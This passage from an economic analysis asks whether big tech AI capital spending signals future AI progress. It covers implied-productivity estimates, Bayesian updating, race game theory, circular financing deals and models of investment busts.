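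They also offer a spreadsheet, the *AI transition calculator*, for trying other inputs. The table below changes one input at a time. The 15% depreciation result is theirs, and the other alternatives come from putting different numbers into their equations.

| Change to the calculation | Implied rise in productivity |
|---|---|
| None (main estimate) | 2.7 times |
| 2026 capex of $795 billion, in line with October guidance | 2.7 |
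| 2027 capex no higher than the original 2026 forecast | 2.4 |
| Spending in 2024–2026 only | 2.0 |
| Equipment loses 15% of its value a year | 2.2 |
| Equipment lasts three years | 3.0 |
| Required return falls from 15% to 10% | 2.2 |
| Half of 2022 capex, and the same amount each year since, had nothing to do with AI | 4.4 |

The 2027 estimate matters most among the spending figures because it makes up 44% of the four-year total and is the least certain. The 15% depreciation rate assumes that a third of the capital is buildings and power equipment that last 20 years and the rest is computing equipment that lasts five. Wachter and Wachter think the required return has, if anything, risen, which would make the implied jump larger. None of these changes brings the answer much below a doubling, but the results vary too much to treat 2.7 as precise.

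Companies competing for the same customers may together build more than the market needs, so Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor in 2027. Capex is in billions of dollars.

| Company | Capex in 2022 | Capex, 2024–2027 | Implied rise in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 700 | 2.0 times |
| Meta | 31 | 441 | 2.5 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 579 | 3.1 |
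| Microsoft | 24 | 534 | 3.6 |
| Oracle | 5 | 198 | 6.1 |
| All five | 155 | 2,452 | 2.7 |

Oracle's result is three times Amazon's partly because Oracle started from a very small base and has been expanding into a market where its rivals were already large. Amazon's 2022 spending also included warehouses and logistics, which makes its later increase look smaller. The gap therefore doesn't show that Oracle is three times as optimistic about AI. Oracle's result is also sensitive to rounding, since the formula gives 6.7 if we use its exact 2022 capex of $4.5 billion instead of the rounded $5 billion. Meta and Alphabet, which have the most direct view of their own frontier models, come out fairly close to the overall figure.

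### Productivity, capability and timing

The 2.7 figure is an estimate of the jump that managers believe has happened. Wachter and Wachter say it matches the real jump only if the companies, taken together, are not destroying value. The calculation therefore assumes that the companies' judgement is sound and can't be used as evidence that it is. Wachter and Wachter also write that the jump had appeared in investment data but not yet in productivity data, and that if it never appears there, the buildout will be the largest misallocation of capital in history.

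Other methods give much lower estimates. In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated, based on the tasks AI could take over, that it would raise productivity across the economy by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. In Wachter and Wachter's most cautious scenario, AI adds about 5% to gross domestic product by 2030. Productivity and gross domestic product are different measures, but that doesn't explain most of the gap.

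Earnings offer a way to test the companies' belief. Jessica Wachter said in a June conference call that the companies' earnings need to rise by roughly as much as their productivity (The Capitol Forum, *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth, and the Economics*, 2026). She thought they probably would, though perhaps not until 2034. She also stressed that the 2.7 figure applies to AI capital, not the whole economy.

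Productivity in this model is an economic quantity, and it can rise without any improvement in AI models. Suppose a data-centre owner can find customers for only half of its chips. Over the next year, many businesses learn to use existing AI models, and the owner rents out the other half too. Its capital now produces twice as much, although the AI models are no more capable. This would appear in Wachter and Wachter's equations as a rise in z. AI models could also become much more capable without raising productivity, if competition drove prices down so far that the companies earned no more from their equipment.

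Demand for existing AI services seems to explain part of the spending. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card for the AI boom*, found both strong demand and enormous spending in the October results of Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon. By March 2026, Microsoft's commercial customers had signed contracts for $627 billion of future revenue, up 99% in a year. A company with orders like these has a reason to build even if it expects next year's models to be only slightly better. The customers may have been counting on better models when they signed, but we can't tell from the contracts alone.

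The timing of the jump matters even more for a forecaster. Wachter and Wachter date it before 2024 and treat the spending since then as companies catching up. On that reading, the 2.7 figure contains no forecast of further gains. They also discuss future jumps, but they assume the probabilities rather than estimating them from the investment data. They suppose a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030, which gives a 25% chance of no further jumps, a 50% chance of one and a 25% chance of two. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty.

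Companies may nevertheless be building partly for gains they expect later. They have to order equipment before they know how productive it will be, so even a chance of another jump makes them want more of it now. If the chance is p, the model multiplies the capital they want by:

[(1 − p) + p × x^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

If p is 50% and x is 2.7, this comes to about 1.8, so companies would want nearly 80% more capital because of a jump that might never happen.

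Very different beliefs can therefore produce the same spending. A past 2.7-fold jump with no prospect of another would justify the same capital stock as a past 1.9-fold jump with a 50% chance of another 1.9-fold jump the following year. We can't tell from spending totals which of these is closer to what companies expect. Wachter and Wachter get a single answer only because they assume that nobody was anticipating further jumps before 2028.

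Companies could justify their spending through 2027 with expectations much more modest than the boldest public forecasts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has predicted a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Wachter and Wachter translate this into 300 million extra workers producing $52 trillion a year, about 22 times what the AI sector would produce after the first jump. Getting there would take roughly three more jumps of the same size. However, shortages of chips and power may be keeping companies from spending as much as they would like.

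Companies' accounting gives a more mixed picture of what they expect. In February 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the faster development of technology, particularly AI. Meta lengthened the assumed life of its servers to five and a half years from the start of 2025, which it expected to reduce that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion. Two well-informed companies thus reached opposite conclusions about similar equipment. These choices are weak evidence about AI models, however, because they concern how soon hardware will become obsolete, and longer assumed lives also make profits look better.

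Shared optimism could also lead all the companies to make the same mistake. *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026) models investors who estimate the extra return on AI capital from noisy evidence. They begin too optimistic, which raises the value of capital and speeds up investment. As evidence comes in, they lower their estimate and valuations fall. The investors reason sensibly from the evidence, but they all start with the same belief, so their agreement doesn't show that the belief is right.

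In Caballero's model, the technology is real, and the capital built during a boom can remain after optimism fades. AI shifts income towards the owners of capital, who save more of it, and their saving lowers interest rates. If companies have installed enough capital before valuations fall, the lower rates make the larger stock worth maintaining. Otherwise, it shrinks back. Caballero does not estimate how likely the present boom is to be of this kind, but his model shows that heavy investment in a real technology can coincide with mistaken expectations.

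### How far should a forecaster update?

Sarma and colleagues give capital investment their top rating, "High", for robustness as a signal of where AI is heading, and rate predictions of specific dates for AGI "Low". These ratings measure how consistent and independent a signal is, not how well it predicts. They think investment shows that the industry believes in near-term progress, but warn that markets can be irrational and that companies can underinvest as well as overinvest.

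It is doubtful that investment independently confirms the forecasts. Sarma and colleagues themselves note that the most aggressive forecasts often come from the companies that invest the most, so the forecasts and the investment reinforce each other. A forecaster who counts a lab's prediction, its backers' spending and a shift towards earlier dates on a forecasting site as three pieces of evidence may be counting one belief three times. Sarma and colleagues add that the hyperscalers have few comparably attractive places to put their money, which could keep spending high even without much conviction.

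What companies believe about AI progress can still be useful evidence. Forecasters can use Bayes' rule to work out how useful, by comparing how likely continued spending would be if AI were reaching a plateau with how likely it would be if AI were going to keep improving. The more these two probabilities differ, the more the spending should change a forecaster's mind.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that frontier models will reach a plateau within a year, before taking the spending into account. She thinks companies would be 60% likely to keep spending as planned if a plateau were coming, and 90% likely otherwise. She then learns that they are keeping to their plans:

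P(plateau, given continued spending) = (0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.12 / 0.84 ≈ 14%

The probability of a plateau falls from 20% to about 14%. If she thinks companies would be 85% likely to keep spending even with a plateau coming, the probability falls only to about 19% (0.17/0.89), so she has learned almost nothing.

Whether 60% or 85% is more reasonable depends on how likely companies are to recognise a plateau in time, and what they would do if they did. The next table splits the figure into those two parts. It assumes that companies that don't recognise the plateau are 90% likely to keep spending, the same as if there were no plateau.

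| Chance that companies recognise the plateau | Chance that they keep spending if they do | Overall chance of continued spending under a plateau | Forecaster's final probability of a plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 60% | 14% |
| 50% | 80% | 85% | 19% |
| 10% | 40% | 85% | 19% |

The private-information argument supports a high number in the first column, at least for a plateau that is already under way. For a plateau several years away, that number should be low, because the companies can't yet see the results that would reveal it. The argument has no bearing on the second column, and even perfectly informed companies' spending would reveal little if they had other reasons to keep building. Signed contracts like Microsoft's are one such reason, and for a forecast that looks only a year ahead, they make a figure near 85% more plausible than one near 60%.

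The forecaster also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If she repeated the 60% calculation after each of four quarterly reports, her probability of a plateau would fall below 5%. But spending in successive quarters follows largely from the same plans, so most of the information in the later reports isn't new. Similarly, capex reported in October was 22% higher than in the previous quarter, according to Fitzgerald, but the companies' full-year guidance had hardly changed since July, so anyone who had already accounted for that guidance had little reason to update. And if her original 20% already reflected the spending boom, she shouldn't lower it again for the same reason.

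With the same invented numbers, a deliberate cut would be much stronger evidence than continued spending. If companies are 60% likely to keep to their plans under a plateau and 90% likely otherwise, then they are 40% likely to cut under a plateau and 10% likely otherwise. A cut would then raise the probability of a plateau from 20% to 50%. If companies were instead 85% likely to keep to their plans under a plateau, a cut would raise the probability only to about 27%.

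## Would companies keep spending even if they doubted further progress?

A company that is unsure whether AI will keep improving might still build data centres because the potential profits are huge, because it wants to protect its existing business, or because it expects to find other uses for the equipment. Its spending is therefore weak evidence of how confident it is.

In October 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had committed $100 billion or $200 billion to AI infrastructure before anyone could tell him it would work (Dina, 2026, *Zuckerberg admits Meta spent $200B on AI without knowing it would work*). When he asked Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, whether he was sure, Wang answered that it wasn't clear at all. In July, Zuckerberg had told staff that work on AI agents had not sped up as he expected. Yet Meta's forecast for 2026 capital spending was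 higher that month than in January, and in October the company raised the bottom of the range again.

### The prize, the existing business and the fallback

In September 2025, Zuckerberg said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that "the risk is higher on the other side" (Fortune, 2025). He worried that superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people, might be possible in three years while Meta was building for five. If being late cost Meta ten times as much as building too early, building early would be the better bet even if the chance of superintelligence arriving that soon were only about 10%, since the break-even point is about 9%.

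Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, made the same comparison in July 2024, when a Barclays analyst asked him whether AI capacity might be overbuilt by the following year. He replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", according to Sherwood News. Alphabet's capex was then $13.2 billion a quarter, about 25% of what it is now. Both executives were defending decisions they had already made, so their statements may overstate how carefully they had weighed the risks. Zuckerberg's later admission is more credible because it doesn't flatter him.

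*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) describes cloud companies' capital spending as partly defensive, since a company that doesn't invest may lose business customers and its partnerships with AI labs. By the paper's simple test, AI equipment pays for itself if yearly AI revenue covers the purchase price divided by the equipment's useful life, plus running costs and the return investors require. A $100 billion data centre that lasts five years, costs $10 billion a year to run and has to return 10% a year therefore needs $40 billion of revenue a year. But if it also kept existing customers from leaving, and they brought in $15 billion of profit a year, the company could sensibly build it while expecting only $25 billion a year of AI revenue. An outsider who assumed the company expected $40 billion would overestimate its forecast by 60%.

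Companies would lose less money if they were wrong about further progress, because they can use the equipment for other things. If a larger training run brings little improvement, a cloud company can rent out the chips or run existing models on them, and Meta can use them for advertising and recommendations. The fallback is worth less if every company needs it at once, because they would all be trying to rent out similar chips.

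### A race between two firms

A simple example shows how rivalry can keep companies spending. Two firms each decide whether to invest 100. If at least one invests, there is a probability q of a breakthrough worth 1,000. A lone investor receives the full 1,000, while two investors split it equally. A firm that doesn't invest loses 300 if its rival invests and succeeds.

If its rival invests, a firm can expect 500q − 100 from investing and −300q from holding back, so investing is better when q is above 12.5%. If the rival holds back, the firm can expect 1,000q − 100 from investing and nothing from holding back, so investing is better when q is above 10%. Each firm therefore invests when q is above 12.5%, whatever the other does. But together they spend 200 for an expected gain of 1,000q, so they can expect to lose money if q is below 20%.

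These are one firm's expected gains and losses when q is 15%:

| | Rival invests | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Firm invests | −25 | +50 |
| Firm holds back | −45 | 0 |

Both firms would do better if neither invested, but then either could gain 50 by investing alone. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and *The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) applies the idea to the large AI companies. An outsider who saw both firms invest could conclude that each put q above 12.5%, but couldn't tell whether a firm's estimate was 15% or 60%.

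The result depends on what a firm loses by holding back and what it can recover after a failure:

| Version of the example | Invest if the rival does, when q is above | Invest if the rival doesn't, when q is above | Pair breaks even when q is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.5% | 10% | 20% |
| Holding back costs nothing | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Holding back costs 900 | 7.1% | 10% | 20% |
| Each investor recovers 40 after a failure | 7.9% | 6.3% | 13% |

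When holding back costs nothing, a firm matches its rival's investment only if the two can expect to make money together. So in the original version, both firms invest at a joint loss because they fear being left behind. When holding back costs 900 and q is between 7.1% and 10%, the firms may both invest or both hold back, and each invests only because it expects the other to. If firms can recover 40, they invest on even weaker expectations.

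*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds similar behaviour in a model of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Under some conditions, competition forces firms to invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose money. The model also includes a catastrophe that would hurt every firm equally, whichever one caused it. Because a firm can't avoid that harm by letting a rival win, the harm doesn't affect its decision about whether to race.

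The two-firm example exaggerates how little spending reveals, because each firm can spend only 100 or nothing. Suppose instead that the firms choose how much to spend, and that each one's chance of making the breakthrough, if there is one, equals its share of their total spending. The winner gets 1,000 and the loser loses 300, so winning rather than losing is worth 1,300. If both spend s, an extra dollar raises a firm's share by 1/(4s). Firms stop adding money when that dollar brings in only a dollar:

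q × 1,300 / (4s) = 1, so s = 325q

Each firm spends about 49 when q is 15% and about 98 when q is 30%, so spending in this version is proportional to confidence. An outsider who didn't know what winning was worth still couldn't work out q from the amount spent, but would see spending halve if confidence halved. Real companies are probably somewhere between the two versions, since they can build a smaller data centre, but a frontier model needs a certain minimum of compute. Rivalry therefore makes it hard to infer confidence from the level of spending, though a change in spending may still indicate a change in confidence.

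### How much extra spending does a race cause?

In *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) found that competition in research could push innovation beyond the level that is best for society. Research could also go too fast while taking too few risks. A monopolist might invest early just to keep potential competitors out, as an established cloud or search company might build before a rival can threaten it.

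The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, has tried to measure the effect for AI. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper by Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, models firms competing for a few dominant positions, with numbers based on company accounts and disclosed deals. In the model's main version, firms invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount. Where demand responds less to price, they invest about three times the efficient amount.

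The 2.7-fold jump in productivity that Wachter and Wachter infer from the spending is sensitive to rivalry between the companies. They assume that the last dollar invested just breaks even, and call this conservative because a higher return would imply a larger jump. In a race, though, part of what a dollar earns for one company comes at its rivals' expense. If the companies now own 1.5 times the efficient amount of capital, and owned the efficient amount in 2022, the implied jump falls to 1.8-fold. If they now own three times the efficient amount, the implied jump disappears. This adjustment is rough, because the BIS model measures efficiency for society as a whole and cloud companies were already competing in 2022.

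The BIS result also depends on the assumption that a few winners take most of the revenue in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the frontier, and Meta launched its first frontier model in October 2026, according to *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). If several companies can keep sharing the market, a company loses less by slowing down for a year, and the race has less effect on spending.

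Competition doesn't always lead companies to do too much, either. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) models two developers deciding how often to release new AI models. When a release costs 0.6% of annual revenue, they release four times a year, while a planner who also counted the benefit to users would choose six. The model covers releases rather than data centres, but it gives a reason not to assume that every kind of AI investment is excessive.

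### Cahn's two probabilities

In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, argued that AI spending had diverged from the scientific evidence. He imagined two estimates of the probability of AGI, one implied by total data-centre capital spending and the other by scientists' reasoning about the technology. He thought the first was rising while the second was falling. The undated essay discusses GPT-5, released in August 2025, and describes 2025 as the current year, so it was probably written that autumn.

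Cahn didn't calculate either probability. His evidence for the second was that progress had "tapered off" despite much larger training clusters, and that prominent researchers and executives had become more cautious. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had declared pre-training dead. (Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, and uses huge amounts of text.) Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder, was forecasting "a decade of agents" rather than AGI in 2027.

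Models have since improved much faster than Cahn's premise suggested, as METR's later time horizons and the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 show. Pre-training doesn't look finished either. According to The Decoder, Pichai said in the summer of 2026 that Google needed a more capable base model, which pre-training produces, to catch up with its rivals. The gains have been largest in programming and mathematics, so they don't settle how close AGI is. But companies that kept building through late 2025 were right about the following year, and forecasters who expected the slowdown to continue were wrong. That is some reason to treat spending as evidence of future progress, although companies in a race might have kept building even if they doubted it.

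A more lasting problem is that we can't infer a probability of AGI from capex. Cahn himself wrote that Microsoft and Amazon seemed increasingly interested in getting customers to adopt existing AI, while Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave were betting on AGI. Microsoft and Amazon account for over half of the capex that the four largest spenders plan for 2026. If Cahn was right about their motives, and those motives haven't changed, most of that spending isn't a bet on AGI.

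He had given another explanation for high spending in an earlier essay, Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*. The essay argues that the world's only AI company would build slowly, even if it knew that AI would matter as much as the internet. That company would wait for revenue and see which cooling systems worked, because today's data centre may not suit tomorrow's models. Real companies hurry because their rivals are building too and may buy the land and power they need. If this is right, rivalry could push spending beyond what the science supports, even if every executive agreed with the scientists.

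### Suppliers' money and managers' optimism

Some orders for chips and computing power are weaker evidence of demand than they seem because the seller helps pay for them. In one common arrangement, a chipmaker or hyperscaler buys a stake in an AI lab, and the lab commits to buying the investor's chips or computing power for years. The International Monetary Fund reviewed 14 such circular deals made since 2023. Investors put in about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*).

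Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI lab, and the lab spends it all on chips that cost the chipmaker $3 billion to make. The chipmaker gets its $10 billion back, so its stake in the lab has effectively cost it $3 billion. If it couldn't have sold the chips elsewhere, the deal makes sense as long as it thinks the stake is worth more than $3 billion, but outsiders see a $10 billion investment and a $10 billion order. During a shortage, it could have sold the chips to another buyer, so the stake costs it the full $10 billion. Circular deals like this therefore make investment a less reliable sign of what companies believe, especially when other demand for chips is weak, which is when forecasters most need to know.

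Outsiders can't easily correct for this. The BIS has warned that companies often disclose little about the terms of such deals, according to Quartz (2026). The promised revenue also exceeds the funding, so even if the labs and other recipients spent the full $950 billion on their commitments, they would still need another $450 billion from customers or new investors. Still, a supplier that accepts such a promise must have some confidence that the customer will be able to pay, so the deals are some evidence of expected demand.

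Managers may also be sincerely too optimistic. Even if their errors cancel out on average, the most optimistic companies build the most. Suppose five companies put the chance of a breakthrough at 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%, and each invests if its estimate is above 12.5%. The average estimate is 15%, but among the three that invest it is 20%. A forecaster who looks only at the companies that are building is therefore looking at an unusually confident group.

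### What limits a race

A company can't keep making losing bets unless it has plenty of money. In the original two-firm example with q at 15%, each attempt fails 85% of the time, so a firm that starts with 300 has a 61% chance of losing everything in three attempts. According to Republic World (2025), Zuckerberg similarly said that Meta was not at risk of going out of business but that smaller AI labs could run out of cash.

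Large companies are less able to fund continued spending from their own cash than they were. *Why the AI capex cycle is built to persist* (Eiswert, 2026) argued in January 2026 that hyperscalers could keep racing for two or three more years, partly because they generated so much cash. But by the third quarter Meta's free cash flow was minus $2.1 billion, compared with $10.6 billion a year earlier. Hyperscalers now issue 10% of the world's investment-grade bonds, up from less than 1% in 2024, according to *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026). Lenders don't share in the extra profits if a company wins the race, so they have little reason to fund a bet that will probably lose money. In autumn 2026 some became less willing to finance data centres. But lenders to Alphabet can rely on its search profits for repayment, so their willingness to lend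 doesn't necessarily reflect a view about AI.

Some firms may also drop out because they have fallen behind. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* shows that a follower may give up even when its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's, unless it can jump ahead. In Hussain's model in *Fundamental and Secondary R&D Races*, doubt about whether a breakthrough is possible at all reduces investment, while more rivalry raises investment at first but lowers it in the long run. If AI companies behave this way, competition could keep them spending despite their doubts for a while, but not indefinitely.

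Shareholders sometimes punish heavy spending. Google's shares fell 5% the morning after Pichai's 2024 remarks, according to Quartz, partly because capex was about $1 billion higher than analysts expected and partly because YouTube's performance disappointed them. Yet Meta's shares rose more than 5% in after-hours trading in October 2026, even though it reported negative free cash flow and much higher capex, because revenue beat expectations. Investors also worry about falling behind. In July 2026, analysts pressed Pichai on whether Google had ceded the frontier to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Next Web. Because shareholders object to both wasteful spending and falling behind, they don't give managers a clear reason to cut.

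Managers can also be too cautious. The person who approved a failed data centre is easy to blame, while few people notice a missed opportunity. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, repeatedly warned Zuckerberg that failure would be enormously costly, and a company where her view prevailed might spend less than its expectations justified. Microsoft reported in October that demand still exceeded supply, which suggests that rivalry hasn't yet left the industry with much idle equipment. However, some of that demand comes from AI labs that pay with their suppliers' money.

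## Would spending collapse if progress stalled?

Companies that keep building despite their doubts might still stop if they became sure that AI had plateaued. How far spending fell would depend mostly on how useful existing models are. If the hyperscalers stopped adding to their equipment, their capital spending would fall by about half, even with every data centre in full use. It would fall less if customers kept finding uses for existing models, and more if the companies had already overbuilt.

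### The warnings

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped found modern AI, told The Guardian in January 2026 that there was "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall", meaning an unforeseen difficulty that nobody solves quickly. He thought this could cause a financial crash, because many of the people investing trillions in AI expect it to keep advancing at about the current pace. But he also called a stall unlikely, according to Landymore in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*.

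The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, warns that weak revenue could lead to sharp cuts in investment. A plateau could cause weak revenue, but so could slow adoption of models that are still improving, or competition that pushes prices down.

In October 2025 David Cahn of Sequoia Capital went further than Bengio and wrote that "nothing short of AGI" would justify the investments then proposed for the coming decade. The technology analyst Benedict Evans disagreed, arguing that AI could transform advertising, search and software without becoming AGI. He compared AI spending with the roughly $600 billion that oil and gas companies invest each year. Four hyperscalers together now plan to spend well over $600 billion this year, so the comparison is less reassuring than it was. Evans's main point still matters because a company building for better advertising and search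 has less reason to stop when models stop improving.

Falling investment could also cause a plateau. *Finance and AI Timelines*, a forum post responding to the April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, predicted that investors would demand profits in the next bear market. AI labs would then move people and compute from research to products, and progress would slow. It predicted this would happen within 12 to 18 months. OpenAI now sells advertising, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have pursued business customers, but their models kept improving. If lower spending did slow progress in this way, the fall in spending would be harder to reverse, because there would be fewer advances that might revive it.

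### The accelerator effect

If a company's stock of equipment, K, grows at a rate g and loses a share δ of its value each year, the company invests:

I = (g + δ) × K

Investment therefore falls when growth slows, even if the company goes on using everything it has. Economists call this the accelerator effect.

Suppose a company has equipment worth 100, which loses 25% of its value a year, and wants 50% more by next year. It has to invest 75, with 25 for replacement and 50 for expansion. Growing by another 50% the following year, from 150, would take 112.5. If the company decides instead that 150 is enough, it invests only 37.5 to replace what wears out, which is half what it spent the year before and a third of what it had planned to spend.

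The hyperscalers' figures are similar. Using Wachter and Wachter's totals and the same 25% depreciation, the five companies' equipment will be worth about $1,430 billion at the end of 2026 and would grow by 51% in 2027. If the companies wanted no growth in equipment in 2027, they would spend about $360 billion instead of $1,090 billion. That is 53% less than the 2026 forecast, but only slightly less than they spent in 2025. Spending would stay at its 2026 level only if they wanted 28% more equipment.

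The first year could be worse than this, because fast-growing companies own mostly new equipment. Suppose equipment lasts four years and a company's purchases have grown by 50% a year, from 100 to 150, 225 and 338. If the company stops growing, the next year it has to replace only the 100 it bought in the first year, so its purchases fall by 70%, from 338 to 100. They then rise to 150, 225 and 338 again as it replaces the equipment from the boom years. Spending would recover sooner if newer chips quickly made the old ones not worth running.

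### A path without further breakthroughs

Wachter and Wachter's model, which infers a 2.7-fold jump in AI productivity from spending up to 2027, also shows what companies would do if no further jump came. The model gives another jump a 50% chance in 2029 and again in 2030. If neither comes, spending goes as follows:

- In 2028 companies don't yet know what will happen. The chance of a jump raises the stock of equipment they want from $1,669 billion to $2,966 billion, so they invest $1,715 billion.
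- In 2029 there is no jump, but there is still a 50% chance of one in 2030. The companies keep the stock they have and spend $741 billion on replacement.
- In 2030 there is again no jump, and the chance of one drops to the model's long-run value of 4% a year. The companies now want only $1,763 billion of equipment. What they have is worth about $2,225 billion even after a year's depreciation, so they buy nothing and would like to sell about $460 billion of it.
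- After that they spend $441 billion a year on replacement.

In 2029 the companies cut spending by 57%, although they are as hopeful about further progress as they were in 2028. They cut because they have finished expanding, which is the accelerator effect. Only the 2030 cut comes from lost hope. An outsider who saw the 2029 cut could easily conclude, wrongly, that companies had stopped believing in further progress.

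Real companies couldn't all sell their surplus at once, because the likely buyers would have a surplus too. They also couldn't build so much in a single year. Wachter and Wachter therefore assume that from 2029 companies close a third of the gap between the equipment they have and the equipment they want each year:

K(next year) = K + (K* − K)/3

K* is the stock they want. The next table, in billions of dollars, compares the original path with two alternatives, one in which companies can't sell and one that applies this rule. All three start from a stock of $2,966 billion.

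| Year | Companies can sell surplus equipment | Companies can't sell | A third of the gap closes each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1,715 | 1,715 | 1,715 |
| 2029 | 741 | 741 | 741 |
| 2030 | −460 | 0 | 340 |
| 2031 | 441 | 95 | 375 |
| 2032 | 441 | 441 | 395 |

Under the rule, companies still buy $340 billion of equipment in 2030 despite having too much, because they reduce the surplus slowly. They might do this if they had signed contracts, or if some kinds of equipment were scarce while others were plentiful. But Wachter and Wachter didn't estimate the one-third figure from data. They chose a simple rule because the standard model of adjustment costs predicts that spending slows steadily after a shock, whereas AI spending has accelerated.

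The model also overstates the 2028 peak, because it starts from $1,669 billion of equipment, while actual and forecast spending adds up to about $2,160 billion. If it started from the higher figure, companies would need to spend only about $1,350 billion in 2028 to reach the stock of equipment they want, and spending would fall 45% in 2029.

The long-run figure of $441 billion is 42% below the 2026 forecast and 16% above what the companies spent in 2025. It doesn't depend on the height of the peak, but it assumes the 2.7-fold jump was real. Wachter and Wachter also consider the possibility that it wasn't and that customers won't pay for more AI. In that case, they would expect falling share prices, missed interest payments and perhaps bankruptcies.

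### Why recognition might be sudden

Spending could fall a long way, but gradually. It would fall suddenly only if most companies changed their minds at about the same time. Economists have built several models in which sensible investors do this.

Joseph Zeira's *Informational Overshooting, Booms, and Crashes* (1999) deals with growth that will stop at an unknown level. As long as growth continues, investors learn only that this level is higher than the one already reached, so they keep raising their estimate of it. When growth stops, they learn the actual level, and the part of the price based on expected further growth disappears.

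Suppose AI productivity starts at 1 and doubles until it reaches a ceiling, which is equally likely to be 1, 2, 4 or 8. Investors at first expect a ceiling of 3.75, the average of the four. Once productivity reaches 2 they expect 4.7, and once it reaches 4 they expect 6. If it then stops at 4, their estimate falls by a third at once, although AI is as productive as it has ever been. A company that had built for a productivity of 6 would have 50% more equipment than it needed. If equipment depreciates by 25% a year, the company could buy nothing for a year and still have too much.

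In Zeira's model, investors can see that growth has stopped. AI companies would probably need two or three new generations of models to tell a plateau from a disappointing release, so they would lower their estimates in stages.

*Shakeouts and Market Crashes* (2007), by Alessandro Barbarino and Boyan Jovanovic, models firms that don't know how much demand there is for their product and can find out only by filling the market. While they can sell everything they produce, they know only that the market is larger than their capacity. When they build too much, the price of their product drops, they learn the size of the market, and they stop expanding. Barbarino and Jovanovic fitted the model to the telecommunications industry from 1971 to 2001.

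They show that share prices can climb before such a crash if two conditions hold. Expanding faster must cost more per unit, so that firms build gradually, and the market must become less likely to run out at the next step the larger it has already proved to be. Suppose the chance of a market being larger than some size halves whenever that size doubles. A firm with capacity of 200 that adds 100 then has a 33% chance of reaching the market's limit. Once its capacity is 900, adding another 100 carries only a 10% chance. But if it adds 450, again growing by 50%, the chance is back to 33%. AI companies have been adding more every year, so a long run of successful expansion hasn't necessarily made the next expansion any safer.

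This model also makes Microsoft's report that demand exceeds supply less reassuring, because every firm in the model sees the same shortage until the market is full. A shortage shows that companies haven't overbuilt yet, but it is weak evidence about whether next year's capacity will sell.

Andrew Caplin and John Leahy's *Business as Usual, Market Crashes, and Wisdom After the Fact* (1994) explains how companies can keep investing when they collectively have enough evidence to stop. In their model, each firm receives private evidence about future demand, and interrupting a project is costly. A firm with mildly bad news carries on, so its rivals don't learn about that news. Eventually the firms with the worst evidence stop. The others infer that those firms had bad news, and stop too.

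An invented example shows how abruptly labs could cut spending. Five labs each think there is a 20% chance of a plateau. Each runs experiments that disappoint 70% of the time if a plateau is coming and 30% of the time otherwise, and each will cut spending once it thinks a plateau is at least 75% likely. After two disappointing results, a lab puts the probability at 58% and keeps spending. If all five labs have had two such results, a lab that saw all ten would put the probability at 99.9%, but each has seen only its own. Then one lab gets a third disappointing result, raises its estimate to 76% and cuts spending. A rival that works out why can add those three results to its own two, which raises its estimate from 58% to 95%, so it cuts immediately.

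AI labs can't keep their evidence this private. Outsiders test each frontier model within days of its release, and researchers move between labs. The labs also use similar methods, so their results aren't independent, and ten bad results would be less conclusive than in the example. This model of private evidence better fits what labs learn between releases and what cloud companies learn about customers' orders.

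Companies may also mistake a general slowdown for a rival's problem. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in the summer of 2025, people began to worry about AI progress in general. Google's Gemini 3 models restored some confidence in November, and the doubts shifted to whether OpenAI could stay in the lead, as Landymore describes. Treating the problem as OpenAI's was right in 2025, but in a real plateau, companies might blame individual labs for several releases in a row and keep building. They would then have more surplus equipment when they finally agreed that progress had stalled.

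### Could adoption take over from progress?

The main argument against a collapse is that customers haven't finished adopting existing models. In a reply to the forum question *How long do AI companies have to achieve significant capability gains*, Vladimir Nesov, who follows the cost and supply of AI compute, thought OpenAI and Anthropic could plausibly each grow to about $100 billion in yearly revenue through adoption alone, with models close to those already available. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $40–50 billion to build, or $10–15 billion a year to rent on a long contract. Each lab could therefore afford about 5 gigawatts for everything it does, at a rent of $50–75 billion a year. Google and Meta could pay for a similar amount from their other businesses.

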